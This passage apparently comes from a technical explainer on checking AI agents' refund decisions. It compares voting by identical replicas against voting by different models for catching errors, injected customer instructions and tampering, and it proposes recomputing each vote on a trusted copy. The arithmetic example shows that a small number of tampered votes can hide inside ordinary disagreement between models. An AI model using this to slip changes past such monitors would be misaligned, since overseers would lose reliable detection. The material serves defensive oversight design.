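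| What goes wrong | Identical replicas | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes one replica's vote | The votes differ | The change may look like ordinary disagreement |
| One processor miscalculates an action | The votes differ | The error may look like ordinary disagreement |
| One model misreads the refund policy | All make the same mistake | The others may outvote it |
| A customer's message contains a malicious instruction | All obey or all refuse | Some may refuse |
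| The refund policy itself is wrong | All follow it | All may follow it |

Identical replicas also miss tampering that affects all of them, such as a change to the weights before anyone copied them.

No single set of replicas is good at both voting on decisions and detecting tampering, because the differences between models that make their votes useful also hide tampering. Suppose three models disagree on 10 per cent of 10,000 refund decisions without any tampering, and an intruder changes one model's vote in 10 cases. Disagreements rise from about 1,000 to about 1,009, well within the normal variation of about 30 either way. Identical replicas with repeatable kernels should produce no disagreements, so even the first changed vote is detectable.

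An overseer can combine the two by letting different models vote and recomputing each vote on a trusted copy of the model that supposedly cast it. The recomputation would catch the intruder's changes, and the vote could still catch one model's misreading of the policy. With three models, each decision requires three generated responses and three prefill checks, so this may be worth doing only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.
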